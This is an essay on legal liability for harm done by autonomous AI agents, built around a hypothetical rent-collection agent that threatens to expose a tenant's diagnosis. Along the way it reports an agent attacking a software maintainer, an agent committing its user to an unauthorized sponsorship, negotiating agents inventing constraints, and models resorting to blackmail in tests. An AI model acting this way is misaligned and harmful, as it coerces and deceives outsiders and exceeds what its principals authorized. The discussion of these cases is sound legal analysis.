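Negligence law still limits these claims because it rarely compensates distress or lost money alone. The tenant would have a stronger claim against the manager in Europe. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the manager is the "controller" of the tenants' data because the manager decides why and how to use it. A controller must pay for harm from unlawful use, including distress, unless it proves it was in no way responsible. In *juris* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice held that a company could not escape this liability just by blaming someone who acted under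 its authority, and blaming its software would probably fail too.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision about a business's liability for its own AI system comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already traveled could apply within 90 days of the ticket date, but the page it linked to ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within a week, but the airline refused the discount.

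In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada had to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812 with interest and fees.

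The decision was based on the airline's own carelessness, not on vicarious liability. Rivers found negligent misrepresentation, which is carelessly making a false or misleading statement that someone reasonably relies on and loses money as a result. But Rivers did not explain what a careful airline would have done to check its chatbot. Air Canada had given no information about how the chatbot worked, so the finding rests on little more than the wrong answer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Hedley, 2024), a message to colleagues, the private law scholar Steve Hedley called it a "low-level decision" with rather superficial analysis. The decision does not bind American courts.

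The tenant could cite *Moffatt* if the manager tried to blame the agent as though it were a separate party. The case is less useful for recovering her losses, because Moffatt's recovery depended on having trusted a company's false statement while buying its tickets. The agent did not mislead the tenant, since it had her diagnosis and might well have sent it.

### How far an employer answers for an employee

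An employer is vicariously liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment, which can include acts the employer has forbidden. A collection company may have to pay when its collector hits a debtor, even if its handbook prohibits violence.

*Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968) shows how broadly a court can define the scope of employment. The Coast Guard ship *Tamaroa* was in a floating drydock in Brooklyn for repairs. A sailor who returned drunk from shore leave late at night turned wheels on the drydock wall, which opened valves and flooded the tanks on one side. The ship slid off its blocks and fell against the wall. The drydock's owner sued the government as the sailor's employer and won (Red Hook WaterStories, *Ira Bushey Vs. USA (1968)*).

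Friendly held the government liable because he thought it fair that an enterprise should pay for accidents characteristic of its activities. He accepted that the sailor had not been trying to serve the Coast Guard, and he did not base the decision on the idea that liability would encourage better precautions. Sailors had to cross the drydock to reach their ship, so it was foreseeable that one of them might damage the drydock somehow, even if nobody could have predicted what this sailor did with the valves. The government would not have been liable if the sailor had set fire to the bar where he had been drinking, because that risk had nothing to do with housing a crew in a drydock.

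The rent-collection agent's threat fits this reasoning well. Collecting arrears means getting money from people who can't or don't want to pay, and excessive pressure is a characteristic risk of that work. Many courts use a narrower test than Friendly's and require the employee to have acted at least partly to serve the employer. The threat would also meet that test, because its purpose was to collect the manager's rent.

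English courts ask whether the wrong was closely connected with the work the employer had authorized. In *Morrison Supermarkets v. Various Claimants* (2020), an employee published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues. The UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket was not vicariously liable, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta. The rent-collection agent was doing its assigned job. The anonymous operator of the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer, however, could argue that the retaliation was not part of that agent's job, which was to improve scientific software.

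### Whether software can take the employee's place

This argument works only if a court treats software like an employee. The American Law Institute's 2006 Restatement of agency law says that a computer program is an instrument of its user and cannot be an agent, even when it malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated. A delivery company is vicariously liable for its driver's careless driving but not for its van's faulty brakes. To recover for the brakes, an injured pedestrian must show that the company maintained the van carelessly or that the manufacturer sold it with a defect. If the rent-collection agent is like the van, the tenant has only her negligence and product claims.

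Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, also doubt the employee analogy, partly because software cannot consent to an agency relationship. They add that a principal is normally held liable because it controls the agent's work, and an AI system's independence weakens that control.

Gervais and Nay agree that an AI system should not be a legal person, but they would still apply the employer's rule to the business that uses it. They treat the agent's written instructions like a job description. If the manager tells the agent to do whatever it takes to recover the arrears, almost anything it does to recover them is within the scope of its work, so giving the agent more autonomy increases the manager's liability.

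Roman law gives some support to holding the deployer or operator liable. Mukherjee and Chang describe how it treated slaves who traded with a fund their master had given them. The slave was not a legal person, but the master was fully liable for deals he had ordered, and liable up to the value of the fund for other deals connected with it. A legal system can therefore hold a person liable for the acts of an actor it does not recognize as a person. But this only shows that a legislature or a high court could adopt such a rule for AI. A trial judge would probably follow the Restatement, although it was written long before software could choose how to collect a debt.

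California's Assembly Bill 316 does not solve this problem for the tenant. Its ban on the defense that an AI system acted autonomously covers businesses that use the system, but the statute does not make the software an employee.

A court that treated the agent like an employee would still have to decide whose employee it was. The software firm wrote the agent's standing instructions and can change them quickly, while the manager gives it work each day. Courts face a similar question when one business lends a worker to another, and they look mainly at which business controlled the work that caused the harm. Here the manager chose whom the agent should pursue, and the firm largely determined how. A court might hold both liable, and their contract might say which of them ultimately pays.

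### Mobley v. Workday

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, the alleged agent is the company Workday and not its software, so the case is not a precedent for treating AI as an agent. Workday sells tools that employers use to screen job applications, and Derek Mobley alleges that these tools discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability.

According to Proskauer's *Job Applicants’ Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss*, the court dismissed the first version of the suit in January 2024 because Mobley had not shown that Workday was an employment agency. In July 2024, it let an amended version go ahead on the theory that Workday was an agent of the employers that used its tools. Mobley had plausibly alleged that these employers delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting applicants or advancing them to an interview.

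Judge Rita Lin has since ruled for the applicants several more times. In May 2025, she allowed Mobley to invite others to join the age claim, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. She later rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination statute does not protect job applicants from practices that are neutral on their face but harm older people more, according to HR Dive. In July 2026, she refused to let Workday appeal that question before the case ended, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

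The ruling most relevant to the rent-collection firm came in June 2026. Workday argued that its liability as an agent under California's employment discrimination statute had to depend on its customers' liability. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Lin disagreed. Relying on a 2023 decision of California's highest court, Lin held that a business that carries out regulated activities for an employer is directly liable for its own part in them.

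Whether Workday's tools discriminated is still undecided. In November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim and to refuse the applicants' request for nationwide class actions. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes Workday calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says its customers switch on and configure the features themselves, and the rent-collection firm would say the same about its landlords.

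The tenant could use *Mobley* to argue that a software firm does not escape liability by blaming its customers. But unlike her, Mobley could rely on discrimination statutes that expressly cover an employer's agents, and he does not have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate because his claims are about the tools' unequal effects. The closest equivalent for her is the federal Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, which prohibits harassment by businesses that collect debts for others and generally does not require intent. But it often does not cover a property manager who was already collecting the rent before the tenant fell behind.

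### Whether the agent can commit an intentional wrong

Vicarious liability normally requires a wrong by the employee. A human collector who threatens to expose a debtor's illness clearly means to frighten her. If software cannot intend anything, an agent that makes the same threat has committed neither extortion nor intentional infliction of distress for which its deployer could be vicariously liable. A court might still find that the agent's conduct fell below a standard of reasonable care, but that would be a negligence claim, with the usual limits on damages. Whether the debtor recovers anything could therefore depend on how courts treat machine intent.

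Gervais and Nay argue that intent in law has never been a report on someone's inner life. Judges infer it from conduct, and they attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay would have courts consider five factors before treating an AI system's conduct as intentional:

- how far the system chose its own methods
- whether it kept pursuing its goal when it met obstacles
- whether its design led people to rely on it
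- how hard its behavior is to explain afterward
- how risky the setting was

Researchers tested two of these factors in experiments. In the first, an agent had to build a working server while the researchers introduced faults such as missing files and blocked permissions. Across 50 trials, it repeatedly changed its methods but never its goal. In the second, pairs of agents negotiated 100 software licenses. They regularly invented budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their instructions, although nobody had told them to bluff.

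The rent-collection agent would meet most of the factors. It chose the threat itself, perhaps after several polite reminders had failed, and it was dealing with a person's home and health. Reliance fits less well because the tenant did not trust the agent. The bigger difficulty is that these experiments show agents pursuing a goal, and an agent can persist in collecting rent without intending to frighten anyone. The agent's written reasoning might be better evidence of intent. If it wrote that the tenant would probably pay because she feared her employer's reaction, that would look much like an email in which a human collector explained his plan to a colleague.

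Mukherjee and Chang would use the agent's behavior to determine what the people behind it did wrong. In place of the usual evidence, they would treat the goals people built into the system as a substitute for intent, its ability to predict outcomes as a substitute for foresight, and its safeguards as evidence of how much care those people took. They call this a "permeable" legal fiction because the court looks through the machine to human choices. A system designed to break the law would be evidence of intent, while a broad goal such as maximizing engagement at all costs would suggest recklessness or negligence.

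Under this method, an instruction to recover arrears would not show that the manager intended a threat. An instruction to recover them by any means, with no safeguards, might show recklessness, which is enough for a distress claim. The test of foresight is harder to apply fairly to the manager. Suppose the agent logged a prediction that the message would distress the tenant, but only the software firm could read the log. The prediction is good evidence against the firm if it ignored its own records, but it is little evidence of what the manager knew.

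The Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin see less need to find intent. In an essay that Gervais and Nay quote, they compare AI programs to agents that lack intentions but create risks of harm to people. They say the law can deal with such agents by ascribing intentions to them or by holding people to a standard of behavior, usually reasonableness. They also argue that a business should not get a lower duty of care by using software instead of a person. A reasonable human collector would not threaten to reveal a debtor's illness, so the manager should not escape liability just because a machine made the threat.

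A court could accept that argument more easily because it could apply a familiar standard without considering machine intent, though Gervais and Nay acknowledge that the recent rulings they rely on do not strictly adopt their approach. A reasonableness standard would also leave the tenant with a negligence claim, which limits damages. To avoid those limits, a court would have to ascribe intent to the agent or create a duty like the one Ramakrishnan proposes for developers.

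### Why a prosecution for extortion is unlikely

Criminal courts are stricter about intent than civil courts. Extortion generally requires a person who uses a threat to get something. In England, the equivalent crime is blackmail, an unwarranted demand with menaces by someone who intends to gain from it or cause a loss. A manager who did not know about an AI agent's threatening message made no such demand.

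*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) analyzes a similar case, mostly under UK law, in which a user tells an agent to make a lot of money and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. Neither the user nor the developer intended a crime, and the agent is not a legal person, so possibly nobody is guilty. Krook considers this unjust and would make users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge.

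Gervais and Nay suggest prosecuting people who recklessly deploy such systems in high-risk settings. Recklessness means consciously ignoring a serious and unjustifiable risk, and deliberately avoiding the truth could support a finding that a deployer knew of the risk. But recklessness would not normally be enough to convict someone of extortion, and the usual American offense of reckless endangerment requires a danger of death or serious injury, so legislatures would probably need to create a new offense.

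The manager's position would change if the manager learned of the threat. Suppose the manager read the message on Wednesday and told the tenant that she still had until Friday. A human would then be knowingly using the threat to get money, and a prosecutor could treat the case much like any other.

### Drift, tool use and joint planning

Gervais and Nay would make the manager liable because the agent had so much freedom. Yao (2026) comes close to the opposite conclusion in *Acting with AI*, which divides interactions between people and AI into three kinds. In pure tool use, a person controls each step, as when the manager asks a chatbot to draft a letter, then edits and sends it. In joint planning, the person typically sets the goal and the AI chooses how to reach it, though the roles can be reversed. In autonomous drift, the AI pursues an aim that nobody gave it.

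One of Yao's examples of joint planning comes from the New York Times. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). Heyneman had not authorized this, but the sponsorship was a way to reach his goal, so Yao does not count it as drift.

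To classify a harmful act, Yao would have a court examine the agent's log and ask four questions. The tenant's case gives fairly clear answers:

| Question | Answer in the tenant's case |
|---|---|
| Did a person set an overall goal? | Yes, to recover the arrears |
| Does a chain of ordinary steps connect the goal to the harmful act? | Yes, the agent threatened her to make her pay |
| Was the act within the agent's abilities and permissions? | Yes, it could read the mailbox and send email |
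| Did it cross a high-risk line without confirmation? | Yes, it seriously affected an outsider |

The threat therefore counts as joint planning. The fourth answer means that the agent should have asked for approval first, but it does not change the classification. If the agent had instead sent the tenant abuse about her politics, unrelated to the rent, that would have been drift.

Yao then compares the manager with someone who hires an independent contractor. A homeowner is generally not liable for how roofers work, because the homeowner asks for a new roof and leaves the method to them. The manager likewise set a goal and did not choose the method. Unless the manager controlled or knowingly approved the method, Yao would therefore place liability on the software firm or the laboratory that built an agent able to take such a step without asking. If the manager knowingly let the agent use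 any method or ignored warning signs, Yao would let a court assign some of the fault to the manager.

The comparison with a contractor is weak for two reasons. Courts usually ask whether the person who hired the worker had the right to control how the work was done, even if they never used that right. The manager could have rewritten the agent's instructions, required approval for each message or switched the agent off at any time, which is more control than most employers have. A roofing company is also a separate business that the victim can sue and that can buy insurance, while the agent has no money. Without Yao's exceptions, the rule would also reward a manager for giving vague instructions and never checking the results.

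Yao's rule for drift is also open to question. It treats drift like an employee's "frolic", a departure from work for the employee's own purposes, so the operator is not liable and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design. But the sailor in *Bushey* had not been doing anything for the Coast Guard either, and Friendly still held the government liable. If agents are known to drift from their tasks, a court following Friendly could decide that drift is a characteristic risk of using them.

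Yao's use of logs is the part of the proposal with the most practical value to the tenant, who has only the message she received. The software firm probably has a record of every file the agent opened and every draft it wrote. Yao argues that if the records are missing or incomplete, the court should be able to draw an inference against whoever controlled them, or require that party to disprove fault.

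### Operators who cannot inspect the model

The manager's best defense is that a property office cannot inspect a language model, retrain it or find out how it behaves with other landlords' tenants. This is a good answer to the claim that the manager chose the wrong product, if the manager had reasonable grounds to trust the software firm. It does not excuse giving the agent access to the whole mailbox or ignoring a complaint, because the manager could have avoided both without technical knowledge. It also would not defeat vicarious liability, if a court imposed it, because employers are liable for employees' wrongdoing even though they cannot know what those employees are thinking.

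Negligence law makes little allowance for inexperience, though the defense sounds more sympathetic from a hobbyist who runs an agent at home for no profit. In *Nettleship v. Weston* (1971), an English court held a learner driver to the standard of a competent one, because the person she injured was hurt just as badly. An amateur's agent can also threaten a stranger as effectively as a company's.

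Hobbyists may also have more control over their agents than many businesses do. A property manager who subscribes to a finished product can change only the settings it offers, while a hobbyist who installs an agent program can choose the model, write the file that sets the agent's character and decide which accounts the agent can use. If the model's weights are public, a skilled hobbyist can also retrain it.

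The *Carroll Towing* comparison can also favor a business. Requiring approval for every message might cost a large landlord thousands of dollars a year and delay useful reminders. A hobbyist loses very little by stopping an experimental agent from contacting strangers overnight, so failing to do so could be careless even if the risk of harm is small.

Vicarious liability is different, because Friendly's reasoning was about enterprises. A business that uses an agent every day can include the cost of occasional harm in its prices and insure against it. A weekend experiment is barely an enterprise. People who make no profit can still be vicariously liable, as a parent who employs a nanny can be for her carelessness. But a court unsure whether to extend the rule to software would be more likely to start with a business.

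European laws set different limits on the exemption for personal use. Data protection law, like the EU AI Act, exempts purely personal use, but in *Lindqvist* (2003) the EU's Court of Justice held that the exemption did not cover a woman who published information on her home page about fellow church volunteers, including one volunteer's foot injury. A hobbyist whose agent posted a stranger's diagnosis online would therefore probably be liable under data protection law, if the victim could identify the hobbyist.

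## The case for liability without fault and the case for limits on liability

If the laboratory, the software firm and the manager all took reasonable care, and nobody can prove a defect, the tenant whom the agent threatened would bear the loss herself in most states. Gabriel Weil thinks the developer should pay in such cases. Others think the law already exposes AI companies to too much liability, and some of them have asked legislatures for protection.

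### Weil's argument for strict liability

The tenant cannot protect herself from the agent, because she did not choose it and cannot switch to a safer one. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) points out that companies have some reason to keep their customers safe, because unhappy customers can take their business elsewhere. Strangers have no such influence, and they bear some of the harm from a system while AI companies and their customers keep the benefits. The companies will therefore spend too little on strangers' safety unless the law makes them pay for that harm.

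Weil also expects courts to examine care too narrowly. If an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver could have used a lighter car. Similarly, Weil expects courts to ask whether a laboratory used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built the system given how little anyone knew about controlling it. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a system can itself be careless, but this does little to support a claim over a popular model that occasionally makes a threat.

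Strict liability would make the laboratory pay for the harm that remains after reasonable care. In the earlier example, a laboratory whose model made only ten threats a year could reasonably leave out a $2 million precaution. Under strict liability it would owe the ten victims a total of $500,000. It still wouldn't buy the precaution, but it would save money if it found a way to prevent the threats that cost less than $500,000.

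Liability without fault would change a laboratory's behavior more where victims can't prove causation. Under negligence law, a laboratory can leave out a worthwhile safeguard that stops fewer than half of all threats, because no single victim can prove that it would probably have stopped the threat against her. If the laboratory had to pay for every threat, it would buy the safeguard.

Weil helped design Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which closely fits the tenant's case. The laboratory would be liable without proof of carelessness if she proved that the threat would be a tort had a person sent it, and that neither the user nor any business that adapted the model had intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. The bill would also largely solve the problem of missing intent. If a jury would infer that a human sender meant to frighten her, it would presume the same of the agent unless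 the laboratory rebutted the presumption.

The foreseeability condition could still defeat her claim. The laboratory could argue that the software firm should have foreseen the threat, since blackmail by AI models has been widely reported. If that argument succeeded, she would have to sue the firm in negligence, which rarely compensates distress. As such threats become better known, the bill would help fewer of the people who receive them.

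### Who pays for the benefits

Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability would make laboratories hold back useful abilities, because they earn only part of the benefit of their models. An English judge answered this kind of objection in *Powell v. Fall* (1880), after sparks from a traction engine burned a haystack. He reasoned that if a machine's earnings cannot cover the damage it does, the public is better off without it. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, prefers that governments reward the benefits through grants, tax credits or prizes and leave liability to charge for the harm.

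Ramakrishnan doubts that subsidies would work. A laboratory with a large general subsidy would still have an incentive to suppress any behavior that might lead to a lawsuit. Only a subsidy for that specific behavior would offset the incentive, and no government could list and price everything a general model does.

This objection has less force against liability for threats than against liability for medical advice. A model that sometimes gives a wrong answer about a dose also gives millions of right ones, whereas nobody benefits when an agent blackmails a tenant over her diagnosis. If liability for threats made models overcautious, the public would lose only the legitimate messages they refused to write. Ramakrishnan accepts that strict liability for egregious malfunctions would mostly avoid the problem, but would rather let juries infer carelessness from such malfunctions. Under that approach,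 the laboratory could still avoid liability to the tenant by proving that it was careful.

### Whether AI is an abnormally dangerous activity

Judges could impose strict liability without new legislation if AI development counted as an abnormally dangerous activity. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI with blasting near other people's homes and keeping a pet tiger. People who do these things must pay for the harm they cause even if they took reasonable precautions. The doctrine grew out of *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbor's mine.

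Under the American Law Institute's current test, an activity is abnormally dangerous, and so subject to strict liability, if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. The institute's 1977 version used six factors, including how far the activity's danger outweighs its value to the community. Van der Merwe and colleagues thought in 2024 that frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, because few firms do it and their models might become able to carry out cyberattacks unaided. They also said that courts rarely add activities to the list.

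A threat about a diagnosis does not meet the first part of the test, because it risks fear and lost income, not physical harm. Care can probably remove most of the danger, which also weighs against strict liability. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway car in a yard near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to make the shipper strictly liable, reasoning that careful handling could have prevented the leak and that negligence law was enough to encourage such care. A laboratory would make the same argument about blackmail and cite the training that greatly reduced it. Better safety training therefore weakens the case for strict liability but strengthens the negligence case against laboratories that do not use it.

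Common usage is also an obstacle to liability without fault. The institute's commentary treats electricity transmission as common even where one company runs all the wires, because the wires are everywhere. Agents that send email for landlords are becoming widespread too, even though only a few companies train frontier models.

Courts have also refused to apply the rule to companies that sell dangerous products for others to use. Ramakrishnan cites *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), in which Oregon's highest court rejected strict liability for a gun maker. That precedent would help a laboratory that publishes its model's weights, but it is a weaker defense for a laboratory that runs the model on its own servers and so never gives up possession.

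Some advocates of liability without fault would limit it to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. This limit is more plausible for catastrophes than for coercion, though Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw the line. If a court found the ability to attack a power grid abnormally dangerous, it would still have to decide how to classify the ability to find flaws in sophisticated code, and then in simple code. Coercion doesn't involve a separate ability that a court could single out, because a model that can write a firm, lawful reminder about rent can also write a threat.

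### Harms too large to pay for

Strict liability can also fail as a deterrent when a disaster would bankrupt the company. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of damage, and who can choose one of three safety programs or none. The table shows the cost of each choice under strict liability. The developer's cost includes at most the $5 billion it could lose, while the cost to society includes all the damage.

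| Safety program | Cost | Chance of disaster | Total expected cost to the developer | Total expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

A self-interested developer picks the basic program, although the comprehensive one is far better for everyone else. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law works better because more care can free the developer from liability altogether. On these figures, that is true if courts accept the advanced program as reasonable care, because the developer would rather pay $50 million and have no liability than face an expected cost of $60 million. But if courts demanded the comprehensive program, the developer would still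 do better to choose the basic one and risk bankruptcy.

Weil proposes dealing with very large risks by combining strict liability with wider and more flexible punitive damages, as summarized in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. A developer would have to pay when its model does limited harm in a way that could have been catastrophic, while it still has the money to do so.

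Ramakrishnan extends the bankruptcy objection to a model that blackmails people on a wide scale. The objection hardly applies to the tenant's case. Even a thousand such threats at $50,000 each would cost $50 million, which a leading laboratory could afford but a small software firm or a hobbyist could not.

### The owner of a dangerous animal

The law on animals might suit AI agents better, because it covers common and useful animals and makes liability depend on what the keeper knew. In *May v. Burdett* (1846), an English court held a monkey's owner liable for biting a woman because he had kept it knowing that it attacked people, although she had not alleged carelessness. Under the American Law Institute's modern version, a keeper is strictly liable for physical harm caused by an animal's dangerous tendencies if they are abnormal for its kind and the keeper knows or has reason to know of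 them. For a wild animal such as a tiger, the victim need not prove that the animal had a known dangerous tendency.

Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* illustrates strict liability with a neighbor's dog that gets through a fence and damages a car. The traditional rule is narrower and applies only if the neighbor knew the dog tended to do such things, though many states have dropped that condition for bites. An owner can learn of the tendency before the dog hurts anyone. In *Collier v. Zambito* (2004), New York's highest court said growling, snapping or baring teeth could be evidence of such a tendency.

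If the law on animals were applied to AI, it would matter most for a laboratory that knows its model sometimes threatens people, has trained it as well as anyone could, and keeps offering it. A court might excuse that laboratory under negligence law, but not under the law on animals. The animal rule would add little against a manager who ignores complaints, because that manager is careless and could already be liable for negligence.

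One weakness of the comparison is that an animal's dangerous tendency must be abnormal for its kind. In the 2025 experiments, models from several developers resorted to blackmail, so a laboratory could have argued then that its model was no worse than the rest. The tenant would have had to argue that language models are dangerous as a class, like tigers rather than dogs. Abnormality is easier to show now that some models almost never attack outsiders in tests and others still do, but relying on it makes a laboratory's liability depend on how well its rivals' models behave.

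It is also unclear who counts as the model's keeper. The rule for animals applies to the person who has the animal, not the breeder who sold it. A laboratory that runs its model for customers resembles a stable that rents out horses, while one that publishes the weights resembles the breeder. A model's tendencies also depend more on its surroundings than a dog's do. The same model may threaten tenants under one firm's instructions and write to them politely under another's. However, a threat is evidence about every copy of the model, whereas a bite is evidence about only one dog.

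The American rule, like the one for dangerous activities, covers only physical harm, so the tenant would have a claim only if they fell ill. England's Animals Act 1971 counts impairment of a person's mental condition as injury. A legislature that wanted a similar rule for AI agents could define injury the same way or cover coercion explicitly.

### The case for limits

Some harm from AI is mainly the fault of the person who misused it. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into someone's crypto wallet. Making the developer pay merely because the lessons were good would be strange. Ramakrishnan concedes that even negligence law could discourage such products, because lawsuits are expensive and juries make mistakes. Ramakrishnan proposes that judges dismiss more weak cases early, while supporters of immunity want the protection written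 into a statute.

Liability may also favor large firms. Kevin Frazier, an AI researcher at the University of Texas law school, fears that differing state rules would hold back smaller developers. A leading laboratory can hire lawyers in every state, but a start-up might not survive one lawsuit, even if it wins. Weil replied to Frazier that strict liability has no compliance rules that could vary between states. That addresses compliance costs, but a start-up could still face a judgment it cannot pay.

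The complaint that liability punishes makers for other people's choices is weakest when an agent coerces someone without being told to, because nobody chose the threat. The complaint has some force where the manager chose to give the agent access to the whole mailbox.

The evidence on innovation comes from other industries and is mixed. Ramakrishnan cites the legal scholar Nora Freeman Engstrom, who found that vaccine research flourished after Congress shielded manufacturers from most lawsuits. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied companies that supplied general-purpose plastics for medical implants. When lawsuits over implants made supplying implant makers riskier, patents for new implants fell sharply, while patents for the plastics hardly changed. An AI laboratory that feared lawsuits might likewise withdraw its model from debt collection but keep offering it for other uses.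 But W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found in 1993 that moderate liability costs were associated with more product research, and only very high costs with less.

Ramakrishnan cites several studies in which bad publicity from lawsuits deterred companies more than the money they had to pay. Another study found that private lawsuits helped start car recalls, partly because plaintiffs paid engineers to examine the designs. These findings support keeping some inquiry into fault, since plaintiffs who don't have to prove carelessness have less reason to uncover it. They also count against broad immunity, which would end many cases before anyone saw the company's records.

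### Immunity in exchange for disclosure

Many AI companies already limit their liability by contract. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* describes how software developers disclaim all liability in terms that customers must accept. The tenant never accepted those terms, so they do not bind her, and only a change in the law could limit her claims.

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes immunity as a "carrot" that a legislature can offer to developers who accept audits or publish information about their systems. The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, a bill before the U.S. Congress that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would make such an offer. It would protect developers from liability for their products' errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the products to serve a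 client. The developer would have to publish a report on the model's testing and limitations, along with the instructions that shape its behavior, and update both within 30 days of finding a serious new failure. A developer that acted recklessly would lose the protection. Lummis's office argues in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* that legal risk and differing state rules discourage investment in these tools.

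The RISE Act would probably not affect the tenant's claim, because a property manager may hold a license but is not clearly the kind of professional the bill describes. If the landlord had hired a law firm and the firm's AI agent had sent the threat, the laboratory could try to use the bill's shield, which is not limited to claims by the firm's own clients. The laboratory would then have to argue that the threat was an "error", which the bill defines as a false, misleading or incomplete output, or a failure to do what the product claims to do. An accurate threat to reveal a real diagnosis does not fit that definition well. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and LegisTrack's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) lists it only as introduced. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

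The Illinois shield bill, SB 3444, would protect developers from liability for "critical harms", which BillTrack50 (2026) summarizes as large-scale loss of life or property damage. A developer would qualify if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The Illinois General Assembly's text covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or at a computing cost above $100 million, so it would mostly help the largest companies.

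OpenAI supported the bill. Fortune (2026) quoted experts who considered it a very weak approach to corporate liability and did not expect it to pass. It has since stalled, and the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). A rival bill, SB 3261, would make developers liable if a model caused a child severe emotional distress, but it would not help an adult tenant. In July, Illinois enacted SB 315, which does not give developers immunity in return for audits but, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats, requires large developers to undergo independent audits every year and publish redacted reports.

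The tenant's loss is far too small to be a critical harm, so SB 3444 would not have affected her claims. A federal law could affect them more. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that senators were negotiating a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. Tort law is mostly state law, so whether ordinary claims like hers survived would depend on the exact wording. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September.

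Recent proposals have moved away from immunity. In October, a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. After winning both houses of Congress in November, Democrats began preparing bills that include company liability, according to EconoTimes's *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

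### Compensation without proof of fault

A compensation fund would pay victims without anyone having to determine who was careless. Haykel calls this approach the "net" and values its speed. In 1986, the United States combined such a fund with a liability shield for childhood vaccines. A tax on each dose finances the fund, and families apply to it before they can sue.

A compensation fund would be especially useful to victims who cannot identify a defendant. Scott Shambaugh, for example, never learned who ran the agent that attacked him in a post, or which company's model wrote it. But the fund would need a way to detect false claims, because anyone can write a threatening email and say that an agent sent it.

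How a fund raises its money affects safety. In the earlier example, two laboratories each run 10 million sessions a year. One spends $2 million on precautions and its model makes 10 threats, while the other spends nothing and its model makes 100. At $50,000 each, the 110 threats cost $5.5 million. If both laboratories paid a flat fee of 27.5 cents a session, each would contribute $2.75 million. The careful laboratory would then spend $4.75 million in total, and the careless one only $2.75 million. If each instead paid for its own model's threats, the careful one would spend $2.5 million and the careless one $5 million. To reward care, a fund therefore has to trace threats to models, which brings back some of the difficulty of a lawsuit.

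A fund might not cover the tenant either. New Zealand has compensated accident victims without proof of fault since 1974, but it generally pays for mental injury only in limited circumstances, such as when the injury follows a physical one. Ramakrishnan sees some case for a government scheme, particularly if AI causes mass unemployment, but asks why the scheme should favor people harmed by AI over people harmed in other ways. A fund for victims of AI agents is still only an idea, and Haykel calls for more research into combining one with liability and immunity.

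### Free speech and Section 230

A threat consists of words, so the defendants might rely on the First Amendment. In *Garcia*, Character Technologies argued that the amendment protected its chatbot's output. Judge Conway was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the output was speech, but she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive it. The rent-collection firm could hardly assert the tenant's right to receive a message the tenant did not want.

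Even if an agent's output is speech, the Constitution may not protect it. American courts have long allowed punishment for extortion because the words are part of a crime. The missing intent is a problem here too, since the laboratory could argue that without an intentional threat there was no crime. But the tenant seeks compensation over a private medical matter, and the Supreme Court gives speech on private matters less protection than speech on public ones, so a court would probably let her claim proceed.

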